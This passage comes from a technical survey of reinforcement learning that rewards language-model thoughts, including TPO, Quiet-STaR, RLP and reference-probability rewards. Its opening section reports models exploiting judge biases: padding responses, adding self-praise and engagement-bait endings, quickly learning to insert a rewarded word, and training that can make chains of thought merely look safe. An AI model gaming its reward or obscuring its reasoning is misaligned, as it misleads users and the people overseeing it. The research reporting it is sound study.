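More samples average out luck but not a judge's biases. If a judge overrates long responses, a thought that plans three extra sections does cause a higher score, so training will reliably reinforce it.

Wu and colleagues saw responses grow by about 15% after a single round of direct training without a correction. They therefore subtracted a penalty for length. If $s$ is a response's score, $l$ its length and $N$ the normalization that GRPO applies to rewards within a group, the corrected score is

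$$s'=N(s)-\rho\,N(l)$$

With $\rho=0.5$, a response whose score is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean score and whose length is 2 standard deviations above the mean length gets an adjusted score of 0.5. A response of average length whose original score is 0.9 standard deviations above the mean keeps its 0.9 and now ranks above it. The researchers chose the smallest $\rho$ that made the preferred responses, on average, no longer than the rejected ones.

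The length penalty applied only to responses, and no score directly rewarded shorter thoughts, but the thoughts became shorter too. Over four rounds, generic thoughts shrank from 815 to 314 characters and specific ones from 2,125 to 1,494. Short thoughts may have led to better responses, or training the model to keep its responses short may have shortened its thoughts as well. The lengths alone don't show which explanation is correct.

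One published example shows how a thought can steer a response toward what a judge likes. A user asks which breed of dog is smallest. The model drafts a response naming the Chihuahua, then suggests adding "interesting facts or tidbits to make the response more engaging". The final response has a heading and more detail, including the claim that exceptional specimens reach "a mere 10 inches (25 cm) in height", which is taller than the average of 15 to 23 cm given in the draft.

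Bhaskar and colleagues tested whether thinking makes a model exploit a judge sooner. They added a reward bonus for any response containing the word "absolutely". After 70 training steps, 96% of the thinking model's outputs contained the word, compared with 19% of the direct model's. By step 100, the direct model had caught up. With the normal reward, the thinking model added fewer bullet points during training than the direct model, but its responses contained more self-praise and ended more often with an offer designed to keep the user talking. Thinking may therefore change both which weaknesses a model exploits and how soon.

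Because the same weights produce thoughts and responses, training one can also change the other. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Qwen3 models on mathematics with thinking switched off. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, while its responses grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and contained ten times as many words such as "wait". The researchers then reset the small part of the model's internal activity that differs between its thinking and non-thinking modes to the original model's values. This removed 75% of the gain, so rewarding responses without thoughts had largely brought back the model's existing habits of thinking. In the other direction, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training a model to produce safe-looking outputs can make its thoughts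 look safe as well.

### Later results on open-ended tasks

TPO relied on a model that could already follow instructions and on preference pairs collected between rounds. Bhaskar and colleagues instead used GRPO, which learns from all eight rollouts for each prompt and samples new ones throughout training. They used about 7,500 real user requests and a reward model that was given only the response. For each thinking model, they trained another in the same way to respond without thinking.

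Most of the models first learned to imitate outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the direct models imitated the same outputs with the thoughts removed. Two base models skipped this stage. The table shows average scores on three chat tests, one of which is scored from −100 to 100.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement, direct | Before, thinking | After, direct | After, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
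| Llama-3.1-8B, after imitation | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after imitation | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after imitation | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after imitation | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no imitation | −28.4 | −28.7 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no imitation | −19.8 | −20.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |

After reinforcement learning, the thinking model was ahead in every case, but the reward doesn't always explain its lead. In the first two rows, the lead was larger before reinforcement learning, so it may come from imitating Gemini's thoughts. The last two rows are better evidence that the reward helped, because these models had no thoughts to imitate and thinking went from a slight disadvantage to a lead of more than five points.

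Prompting alone again hurt performance, even on a much larger model. Telling Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think first lowered its average on two chat tests and one writing test from 39.2 to 20.7. In a blind human evaluation of 50 requests, the thinking version of Llama-3.1-8B beat the direct version 62% of the time. This agrees with the automated judges, but if the two versions were equally good, a sample this small would still favour the thinking version at least this strongly about 6% of the time.

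Thinking seems to help with long pieces of writing too. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards for writing quality, length and format, once with a prompt that asked for a thought and once without. The thinking model's writing scores started close to zero but eventually overtook the direct model's. On a test of 100 writing requests, its Elo rating, which is computed from wins and losses against other models, was about 1,200, compared with about 700 for the direct model. Its thoughts grew longer during training, unlike TPO's. The choice of judge may partly explain the size of the lead, because the test used Qwen2.5-72B and the researchers had built their writing reward model from the same network.

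Thoughts trained for mathematics help much less with writing. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 with non-thinking counterparts. Thinking raised scores on two writing tests by only 0.3% to 1.2%, while it raised one model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics test from 24.6 to 73.9. When writing, the models mostly planned and rarely checked or revised their work the way they did in mathematics.

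Thinking can also make a model worse at obeying exact instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, tested more than 20 models and found that explicit reasoning can significantly reduce their accuracy in following instructions. In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct model scored 75.6% on IFEval, which checks rules such as a ban on commas. After reinforcement learning, the direct model scored 61.2% and the thinking model 57.1%. Since both fell, the researchers blame the reward model, which couldn't reliably detect whether a response obeyed such rules. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), which trained Qwen3 models on word-association games, reports a case in which reasoning became much longer after training and rule violations rose from 7 to 17. Only 8 of 23 measures, including story writing and understanding humour,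 improved for all three model sizes.

Liu and colleagues responded to the lack of revision by teaching Qwen3-8B to criticize and rewrite drafts in its thoughts. They then compared a reward based only on the response with one also based on the quality of the criticisms. Rewarding good criticisms raised the WritingBench score from 82.22 to 83.80 and shortened thoughts by 20%, though two of three scores on a translation test fell slightly.

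This appears to contradict Bhaskar and colleagues' finding that grading thoughts does harm, but the graders had different tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues gave the thought and response to a general reward model. Liu and colleagues had a judge check whether each criticism identified a real problem, proposed a suitable change and led to that change in the response. They also ignored these grades whenever the response lost to a reference text, so a model got no credit for an impressive revision that ended in poor writing.

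## Quiet-STaR and RLP: rewarding thoughts that help predict ordinary text

Answer checkers and judges both depend on a set of prompts that someone has collected. Ordinary documents are far more plentiful, and the text that follows each passage can serve as the answer. Suppose a textbook lists the eight primes below 20 and goes on "and their sum is". A model that has to predict the next token immediately might give 77 a probability of 0.2. If it first writes a thought that adds up the numbers, the probability might rise to 0.5. Since the book continues with 77, the program can reward the thought for the increase.

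A thought can supply reasoning that the text leaves out, such as the obvious steps of a proof. This can improve a real model's predictions because, unlike a perfect predictor, the model doesn't already give every token the right probability.

### Quiet-STaR and a thought after every token

In *Quiet-STaR* (March 2024), Zelikman, Harik and colleagues extended STaR from question sets to web pages. They trained Mistral 7B to write a short thought after every token of a passage and rewarded thoughts that made the following text more probable.

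Writing these thoughts one at a time would take far too long. But a single pass of a language model over a passage gives a prediction at every position, so the program can sample the first token of every thought at once. To keep the thoughts separate, the program gives each thought token access only to the text before its thought and the earlier tokens of the same thought. Each further pass adds one token to every thought. The training passages were 256 tokens long, so twelve-token thoughts at every position take about a dozen passes instead of 3,072.

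The program inserts two new tokens to mark where a thought starts and ends. Their internal representations begin as copies of the one for a long dash, which often signals a pause, and training then adjusts them.

At first, thoughts make predictions worse, because the model has never seen text with such interruptions. Zelikman and colleagues added a small network, the mixing head, to soften this effect. It takes in the model's internal state with and without the thought and outputs a weight $w$ for combining the two predictions:

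$$\log p^{\text{mix}}=w\log p^{\text{thought}}+(1-w)\log p^{\text{plain}}+\text{constant}$$

The constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. When $w$ is close to 0, a bad thought does little harm.

The reward covers several tokens of the real text, because a thought can anticipate what an author is about to say without anticipating the exact next word. Write $x_{\le j}$ for the text up to position $j$, $z_j$ for a thought written there, and $m$ for the number of later tokens that count. The reward is

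$$r(z_j)=\log p^{\text{mix}}(x_{j+1},\dots,x_{j+m}\mid x_{\le j},z_j)-\log \bar p^{\,\text{mix}}(x_{j+1},\dots,x_{j+m}\mid x_{\le j})$$

where $\bar p^{\,\text{mix}}$ is the average over all thoughts sampled at that position. Suppose one thought gives the next four tokens a joint probability of 0.020 and another gives them 0.005. The average is 0.0125, so the rewards are +0.47 and −0.92. REINFORCE then makes the first thought more likely. A separate loss term trains the mixing head and the ordinary next-token predictions.

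The second thought has no effect, because Zelikman and colleagues discarded negative rewards. This made training more stable, though they acknowledge that it may introduce bias. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if negative rewards are kept. Without them, the model learns only from thoughts that score above the baseline. They also tried scoring a single thought against the prediction made without a thought. That worked well, but comparing several thoughts with one another scored about 0.5 points higher on GSM8K and 3 points higher on CommonsenseQA.

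### What the quiet thoughts improved

Training on OpenWebMath, a collection of technical web pages, raised the model's accuracy from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA. The model had not trained on either benchmark, and it had to answer directly, with quiet thoughts between the tokens but no written solution. Training on C4, a more general collection of web text, brought smaller gains, to 8.1% and 42.6%. Longer thoughts helped more. In several runs the scores eventually fell. Zelikman and colleagues think this happened because nothing in the training ties the thoughts to these tests.

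The GSM8K scores are low compared with those from ordinary written reasoning. Mistral 7B solved 40.6% of 128 GSM8K questions when it wrote out its reasoning after "Let's think step by step" and voted over eight samples. Generating quiet thoughts as it wrote raised this to 47.7%, a gain of nine questions.

Most tokens gained almost nothing from a thought. For example, a good model already predicts "ning" after "the person is run". The gains came mostly on tokens that were hard to predict, such as the name of a theorem or the start of a new step in a proof. In one example, a web page was about to explain how to make magnesium nitride. In its thought, the model began writing the equation for the reaction, starting from magnesium, which helped it predict that the text would mention heating the metal. Other useful thoughts were little more than rough guesses at the next words.

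Generating a thought after every token makes the model very slow. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (Huang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral 7B took 3.2 seconds to write 128 tokens after a 256-token prompt, and 52.7 seconds with sixteen-token thoughts. Training with eight-token thoughts instead saved time, but average accuracy on four tests fell from 39.2% to 34.5%.

Huang and colleagues got better results by shortening the thoughts in stages, from 16 tokens to 12 and then 8. The final model averaged 41.7%, so it beat the model with thoughts twice as long. Some of that may come from extra training, because each stage added 50 steps to the first 100. In a last stage they removed the thoughts altogether. A model that predicted each token directly received the reward

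$$r=\log p^{\text{direct}}(x_j\mid x_{<j})-\log p^{\text{thought}}(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

where the second term comes from the model with eight-token thoughts. The direct model averaged 41.0%, compared with 32.0% for the original Mistral, and ran just as fast as the original. Most of the gain therefore survived without any thoughts at inference. On these short-answer tests, the thoughts seem to have been useful mainly as a way of training the weights.

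### RLP and information gain

RLP, short for reinforcement learning pre-training, came from NVIDIA in October 2025. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, allowed much longer thoughts, of up to 2,048 tokens, and scored each one on the single token that follows it. There are no special tokens to learn and no mixing head. The reward is

$$r(z)=\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},z)-\log\pi_\phi(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

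Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, which writes the thought and then predicts the token, and $\pi_\phi$ is a slowly updated copy that predicts the same token without a thought. In the textbook example, the thought raises the probability of 77 from 0.2 to 0.5, so the reward is $\log(0.5/0.2)\approx0.92$ nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). A thought that lowered the probability to 0.1 would receive a reward of −0.69 nats.

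The weights $\theta$ affect this reward in two ways. They determine which thoughts the model writes, and they determine how probable 77 is after a given thought. The full gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x_{<t})+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},z)\big]$$

The second part is ordinary next-token training with a thought in the context. RLP leaves it out by treating the reward as a fixed number and updating the model only through the tokens of the thought. Otherwise, the model could increase its reward just by learning that the number in this book is 77. Training instead has to make the thoughts that lead to 77 more likely. The separation isn't perfect, because the same weights produce both the thought and the prediction.

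RLP's reward is closely related to the quantity that ordinary pretraining minimizes. If $p^\star$ gives the true frequencies of the next token, the cross-entropy of a prediction $q$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}(p^\star,q)=-\sum_x p^\star(x)\log q(x)$$

It is low when $q$ gives high probability to the tokens that actually occur. Averaging the reward for a fixed thought over the possible next tokens gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p^\star}[r(z)]=\mathrm{CE}\big(p^\star,\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)-\mathrm{CE}\big(p^\star,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t},z)\big)$$

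This follows from the definitions, because each average log-probability is a cross-entropy with its sign reversed. A thought's expected reward is therefore how much it reduces prediction error relative to the copy.

A thought is therefore not rewarded merely for making the prediction more confident. Suppose that in some passages the next word is "steps" 70% of the time and "examples" 30% of the time, and that the copy gives each a probability of 0.5. If a thought moves these probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, its reward is +0.34 when the word is "steps" and −0.51 when it is "examples", an average of +0.08. If a thought moves them to 0.95 and 0.05, its reward is +0.64 when the word is "steps" but −2.30 when it is "examples", an average of −0.24.

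### What the lagging copy does

After each training step, the program moves the copy's weights one thousandth of the way towards the model's:

$$\phi\leftarrow0.999\,\phi+0.001\,\theta$$

Hatamizadeh and colleagues give two reasons for this slow pace. If the copy never changed, the model would soon be so far ahead that gains came too easily. If the copy kept up exactly, the difference between them would shrink towards zero, and the model might learn degenerate strategies. They tested four rates, from 0.99 to 0.9995, and the average score was highest at 0.999. But all four scores were between 38.82% and 39.54%, compared with 34.03% for the untrained model.

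The small spread is not surprising, because in the published algorithm the copy has no effect on the updates. For each position, the program samples $G$ thoughts and computes the advantage of thought $i$ as

$$A_i=\frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

This equals the thought's reward minus the average reward of the other thoughts. The copy's prediction is the same number for every thought at that position, so it cancels:

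$$A_i=\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},z_i)-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{k\ne i}\log\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},z_k)$$

If the copy gave 77 a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.2, every reward would rise by 5.3 and every advantage would stay the same. The differences between the four rates are therefore probably due to chance. Like Quiet-STaR, RLP learns by comparing thoughts written at the same point, but it also uses the negative results.

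A thought can then become more likely even though it is worse than no thought. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give an example in which four thoughts earn −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. All four make the prediction worse than the copy's, but the last has an advantage of +0.33. They argue that this update is right because moving probability to the least harmful thought raises the expected reward, and better thoughts can develop from there. Their argument is correct, but the model always has to write a thought, so it cannot learn from training that this position needed none.

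The copy is still useful because the sign of the reward shows whether thinking helps at all, which a comparison among thoughts can't reveal. But the reward needs careful interpretation, because the copy lags behind the current model. Suppose the current model would give 77 a probability of 0.3 without a thought, while the copy gives it 0.2. Of the 0.92 nats, 0.41 then comes from general improvement since the copy's weights were current, and only 0.51 from the thought. The copy could also get worse. If a model trained always to think became worse at predicting without a thought, the copy would gradually do so too, and the measured gain would rise although the thoughts had not improved. Hatamizadeh and colleagues reply that the model itself would have to get worse first and would lose reward. But the reward depends only on the model's predictions after a thought, so a decline in its direct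 predictions would not lower the reward.

The choice of baseline can change whether training makes a thought more or less likely. Suppose a thought raises the probability of 77 from 0.2 to 0.5, while the other thoughts at the same position raise it to 0.6. The thought is more useful than no thought, but training makes it less likely if the baseline is the other thoughts.

### How much RLP improved the models

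The main experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one billion tokens of general text, once with RLP and once with ordinary next-token prediction. All the models then went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning followed by RLVR on mathematics. The table shows average percentage scores on eight mathematics and science tests.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
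|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 30.32 | 39.34 |
| Continued ordinary pretraining | 30.85 | 39.90 |
| RLP | 36.03 | 42.51 |

RLP's headline gain of 19% is relative and corresponds to 5.7 percentage points. Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding with post-training, but RLP's lead over continued pretraining halved afterward, from 5.2 points to 2.6.

Most of RLP's lead came from science questions, on which it averaged 39.68% and continued pretraining averaged 32.01%. In mathematics the two were only about a point apart. The overall average counts mathematics once but science twice, once for each of two ways of sampling answers, which favours RLP. The published mathematics averages also divide the sum of five scores by six. Dividing by five raises the three overall averages before post-training to 31.9, 32.9 and 38.1, and the relative gain is still 19%.

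RLP could in principle reward a thought at every position in a document, but in these experiments the program picked one token per document at random. The shorter runs used 170 million tokens of text over 200 steps of 512 prompts, and rewarded thoughts at only about 102,000 of those tokens.

The source of the text made surprisingly little difference. In the shorter runs, the average rose from 34.19% to 43.36% with reasoning problems, 41.71% with academic papers and 42.13% with a web crawl. This supports the claim that any document can supply the reward. It also suggests that the model learned a general habit of reasoning before it answers, and little from the documents.

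The limit on thought length mattered far more. At 64 tokens, the trained model averaged 11.50%, below the untrained model's 34.03%. Its average rose to 38.89% at 1,024 tokens and 42.17% at 2,048, but doubling the limit again added only 0.04 points.

The researchers also applied RLP to Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, NVIDIA's own 12-billion-parameter model. They gave 250 million tokens of RLP to a version trained on 19.8 trillion tokens and compared it with the version that had continued ordinary pretraining to 20 trillion. RLP therefore used about an eighth of a percent as much additional text. The RLP model averaged 61.32% and the other 42.81%, a lead of 18.5 points. After both models had the same post-training, they scored 68.09% and 65.31%, and the lead fell to 2.8 points. The ordinary model evidently gained most of the benefit of RLP during post-training.

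Some of the early lead may come from learning to give usable answers. A much earlier version of the 12-billion-parameter model scored 11.59% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. Any training that makes a model finish its reasoning and state a choice would raise such a score.

### Rewards for matching the text

RLP came after a simpler scheme from June 2025. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a model think about a passage and then predict what comes next. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. They started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which already wrote long thoughts, and trained it with GRPO on 4,428 competition problems and their solutions. A smaller model first screened out the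 tokens that were easy to predict.

The table shows how often each model predicted the next token correctly, in percent. The three groups contain tokens above increasing levels of uncertainty.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, no thought | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, untrained thoughts | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| After reinforcement pre-training | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

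On the easy tokens, the trained thoughts are 41.8 points better than untrained thoughts and 3.5 points better than no thought. The larger gap mostly reflects how badly the untrained model handled the task, since it had learned to solve problems rather than to guess how a text continues. *LoopRPT* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy on easy tokens fell from 47.49% to 10.70% when it wrote a chain of thought first.

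The training also raised the model's score on 200 mathematics questions from 51.2% to 56.3%. RLVR then raised it to 58.3%, compared with 52.7% for the original model after RLVR alone. Ordinary next-token training on the same solutions lowered the score to 10.7%, and RLVR afterwards raised it only to 13.0%.

Dong and colleagues chose the match reward because a fixed rule is hard to exploit. But like any check of sampled answers, it usually returns 0 when the right token is unlikely, even if a thought has tripled that token's probability. The match reward also favours overconfidence. In the example with "steps" and "examples", a thought that leads the model to predict them with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 matches the text 58% of the time, while one that leads to 0.95 and 0.05 matches it 68% of the time. RLP gives the first thought the higher reward.

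Hatamizadeh and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the same number of rewarded tokens. RLP averaged 45.95% in mathematics and 38.76% in science, compared with 36.66% and 34.38% for reinforcement pre-training. When both methods used the same documents, which gave reinforcement pre-training many more rewarded tokens, RLP's lead narrowed to between one and two points. RLP's own developers ran these tests, and they used a much smaller base model than the one Dong and colleagues had chosen for its existing ability to reason.

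A third option is to have a judge model decide whether a predicted passage is close enough to the real one. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, did this in a stage between pretraining and post-training called thinking mid-training. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, first inserted thoughts into web text, and a smaller model learned to imitate the result. In the reinforcement stage, the smaller model read the start of a passage, wrote its own thought and then continued the text. The large model compared the continuation with the original and gave a reward of 1 if it was close enough and 0 if it wasn't.

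The table shows Llama-3-8B's average scores on five tests, in percent.

| Training before post-training | Tokens used | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.75 | 11.97 |
| Raw text | 10.5 billion | 9.99 | 16.45 |
| Imitation of text with thoughts | 10.5 billion | 22.21 | 34.80 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 11 billion | 33.90 | 38.37 |

Reinforcement added 11.7 points beyond imitation alone, but only 3.6 of those points remained after post-training. The gain from reinforcement also shrank after post-training in NVIDIA's experiments. Most of the final gain came from imitating thoughts written by a much stronger model, which neither Quiet-STaR nor RLP did. With Qwen3-8B, a stronger starting model, imitation lowered the average of the five scores from 59.0% to 42.9%. Reinforcement then raised it to 59.5%, 0.5 points above where it started.

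Tan and colleagues' judge can accept a continuation that makes the same point in different words, which an exact match would reject. But whether a thought counts as useful then depends partly on how close a match the judge requires. The reward also doesn't compare the continuation with one written without a thought, so when a passage is easy to continue, the reward is 1 whatever the thought contains. As in RLP, only the comparison within a group distinguishes a helpful thought from one that makes no difference.

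### The cost of scoring a token

Ordinary pretraining learns from every token of a document in one pass. RLP samples 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, so it may generate 32,768 tokens to obtain a reward for predicting one. Doing this at every position of a 2,048-token document would take up to 67 million tokens, so the researchers rewarded thoughts at only one position per document. With that restriction, a training step took 12.5 seconds, compared with 5.5 seconds for supervised fine-tuning on the same 32 processors.

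A fair test must give ordinary training the same amount of computation as RLP. Hatamizadeh and colleagues estimated that RLP on 170 million tokens uses as much computation as continued pretraining on 6 billion tokens, 35 times as much text. On the same collection of reasoning problems, RLP averaged 43.36% and the larger pretraining run averaged 38.04%. The estimate counts generating a token as equal to training on one, although training takes about three times as many calculations. It therefore overstates RLP's computation, which favours ordinary pretraining in the comparison. RLP compares less well on elapsed time, because a model has to generate text one token at a time but can train on a whole document in parallel.

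The 6-billion-token run shows that RLP's gains did not come from computation alone, but not whether RLP is worth using in a full training pipeline, where the same computation could go to more post-training. In the 12-billion-parameter experiment, RLP's lead was only 2.8 points after both models had gone through the same post-training.

LoopRPT saves computation by applying the idea to looped models, which run the same layers several times before each token instead of writing a thought. Tang and colleagues reward each loop by how probable it makes the real next token, compared with a lagging copy of the model as in RLP, and subtract a penalty for additional loops. After this training, a model with 2.6 billion parameters predicted 37.24% of hard tokens correctly, up from 34.35%, while the average number of loops on those tokens fell from 3.51 to 2.28.

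## Rewarding thoughts by the probability of a reference answer

RLP scores a thought by how well the network predicts the next token of a document after it. When a dataset pairs questions with reference answers, a program can instead score a thought by the probability the network gives the whole reference answer after it. Suppose a question asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, and the dataset contains one. No simple program can decide whether a different proof is correct, but one pass of the network gives the probability of the dataset's proof after a given thought, so the reward requires no answer checker or judge model.

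In February 2026, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, a group centred at Meta, compared several rewards of this kind, all calculated from the same token probabilities. How a reward combines these probabilities affects which tasks it works on, and sometimes whether the model keeps producing thoughts at all.

### The thought as an unobserved variable

A dataset of questions and answers leaves out the reasoning in between. Statisticians call such a missing quantity a latent variable, and they can train a model without observing it by averaging over the values it might take. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, applied this idea to thoughts. Their method, TRICE, maximizes the logarithm of the total probability of the right answer:

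$$\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid p)=\log\sum_z\pi_\theta(z\mid p)\,\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid p,z)$$

The sum runs over every possible thought, so TRICE approximates it by storing one thought per question. In each round the model writes a new thought, which replaces the stored one if it leads to the right answer. Training then makes the stored thoughts more likely and, in the full version, makes failed new ones less likely.

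The logarithm matters most for hard questions. If the model solves a question with probability $s$, the gradient of $\log s$ is the gradient of $s$ divided by $s$, as *RL2ML* (2026) sets out. A question that the model solves 1% of the time therefore counts a hundred times as much as it would under the plain success rate. Davis and Recht saw no reason to prefer such a rescaling, but Phan and colleagues offer one. Under the plain success rate, hard questions contribute so little to the update that the model may never learn to solve them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that ordinary reinforcement learning is only a first-order approximation of the logarithmic objective. The relevant expansion is

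$$\log s=-(1-s)-\frac{(1-s)^2}{2}-\frac{(1-s)^3}{3}-\dots$$

Maximizing the success rate keeps only the term $-(1-s)$. The other terms are negligible when $s$ is close to 1 and large when it is close to 0.

Phan and colleagues tested TRICE on PaLM 2-M, training only a set of vectors placed before the question. TRICE reached 74.7% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 53.5% for STaR. By the end of training, it had found a thought leading to the right answer for 98.8% of the training questions, compared with 80.2% for STaR. But a simpler method, which sampled four thoughts per question and trained on the correct ones, scored 77.9% on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied tasks, TRICE scored 72.8% and the simpler method 64.6%.

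### Combining the token probabilities

TRICE treats a thought as either right or wrong. Later methods score it by the probability, between 0 and 1, that the model assigns to the reference answer after the thought. Let the reference have $L$ tokens, and let $q_t$ be the probability of token $t$ given the prompt, the thought and the earlier reference tokens.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | $\prod_{t=1}^{L}q_t=\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid p,z)$ |
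| Average probability (RLPR) | $\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}q_t$ |
| Log-probability | $\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log q_t=\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid p,z)$ |

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriFree, which rewards a thought by the probability it gives the reference answer. If only one string counts as correct, this reward exactly equals the average reward an answer checker would give after the same thought. For a thought that gives the right answer a probability of 0.3, a checker returns 0 or 1 depending on which answer the model samples, while VeriFree returns 0.3 every time, so its updates are less noisy. Training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with VeriFree raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 33.3% to 46.9%, compared with 47.0% when a second model was used as the checker.

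The equivalence fails when several strings are correct. Suppose the reference is "8/5" and the model assigns a probability of 0.4 to "8/5" and 0.5 to "1.6". The model is right 90% of the time, but its reward is only 0.4.

Multiplying probabilities also makes the reward sensitive to single tokens. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, compare an answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 with one where the first is 0.05. The second product is five times as large, although the change might reflect only a choice between synonyms. The averages, 0.54 and 0.55, are almost the same. RLPR therefore rewards the average probability minus the score that the reference gets without a thought. Yu and colleagues used RLPR to train Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 non-mathematical questions. The model averaged 53.6% on seven tests, compared with 52.6% for training with a rule-based checker and 49.4%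 for VeriFree.

The three formulas differ more on long answers. Suppose a reference has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8. The whole answer then has probability $0.8^{100}$, about 2 in 10 billion, and its logarithm is −22.3. If a better thought raises each token's probability to 0.81, the answer's probability becomes about 7 in 10 billion. VeriFree's reward rises by only 0.0000000005, which is useless as a training signal at that scale, while the log-probability rises by 1.24.

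The average probability also reflects the change, rising from 0.80 to 0.81. Its weakness is that small changes in many easy tokens can outweigh a large change in an important one. Raising one decisive token from 0.01 to 0.5 in a 100-token answer adds 0.0049 to the average. Raising the other 99 tokens from 0.950 to 0.955 adds about the same, though it makes the answer only slightly more predictable. The decisive token's change adds 3.9 to the answer's log-probability, while the other 99 changes together add 0.5.

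### Reinforcing the thought and imitating the answer

As with RLP, the reward depends on the model's weights, so the gradient has two terms. For the log-probability reward it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid p,z)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(z\mid p)+\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid p,z)\big]$$

The left-hand term reinforces thoughts after which the reference is probable. The right-hand term trains the model to imitate the reference, and it is the only term left when the thought is empty. RLP drops this imitation term, but the methods that Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested keep it because they are also meant to produce good answers.

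Zhou and colleagues object that log-probability training makes the model imitate the reference equally strongly after good and bad thoughts. If a thought concludes that 7 apples are left and the reference is 6, the imitation term still trains the model to write 6. They suspect that this teaches the model to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree multiplies the imitation term by the probability of the reference, so the model learns little from such a mismatch. On a long answer, however, the same multiplication nearly eliminates the imitation.

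Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, proposed a compromise called JEPO. It takes the logarithm only after averaging the probability over a group of $G$ thoughts:

$$R_{\text{group}}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid p,z_1)+\dots+\pi_\theta(a^\star\mid p,z_G)}{G}$$

To get the advantage of one thought, the program subtracts the same quantity computed without it.

Suppose a model writes two thoughts equally often, and the right answer has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The average probability is 0.5, and its logarithm is −0.69. Plain log-probability training maximizes the average of the two logarithms, which is lower, at $(-0.11-2.30)/2=-1.20$. The difference of 0.51 is a penalty for inconsistency. A model that skipped the thought and always gave the right answer a probability of 0.31 would score higher on this objective, at −1.17, although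 its success rate would be 31% instead of 50%. With groups of four thoughts, JEPO's average reward for the thinking model is −0.80, and it approaches −0.69 as the groups grow.

Training can close this gap by making the good thought more common or by making every thought lead to the same prediction. Hatamizadeh and colleagues note in their analysis of RLP that the second happens when the model ignores its thoughts. JEPO weakens the incentive to ignore them. It also changes how strongly the model imitates the reference after each thought. In the example, plain log-probability training weights the two thoughts equally, while JEPO weights them 0.9 and 0.1, in proportion to the probability each gives the reference.

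### Results on short answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters each, from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Two of the four datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), had short answers that a program could check. The other two, NuminaProof (about 50,000 theorems and proofs) and Alpaca (about 50,000 general instructions and responses), had long references and no checker. In the main experiments, the model wrote 32 thoughts for each short-answer question and four for each long-answer one. For every reward except JEPO's, the baseline was the average reward of the other thoughts for the same question.

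The table shows Llama's results on MATH. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the reference answer. A perplexity of 2 means that each token is, on average, as uncertain as a coin toss.

| Training | Correct when always picking the likeliest token, % | Correct when sampling at random, % | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 |
| Imitation without thoughts | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.63 |
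| Answer check | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.87 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.14 |
| Average probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 2.95 |
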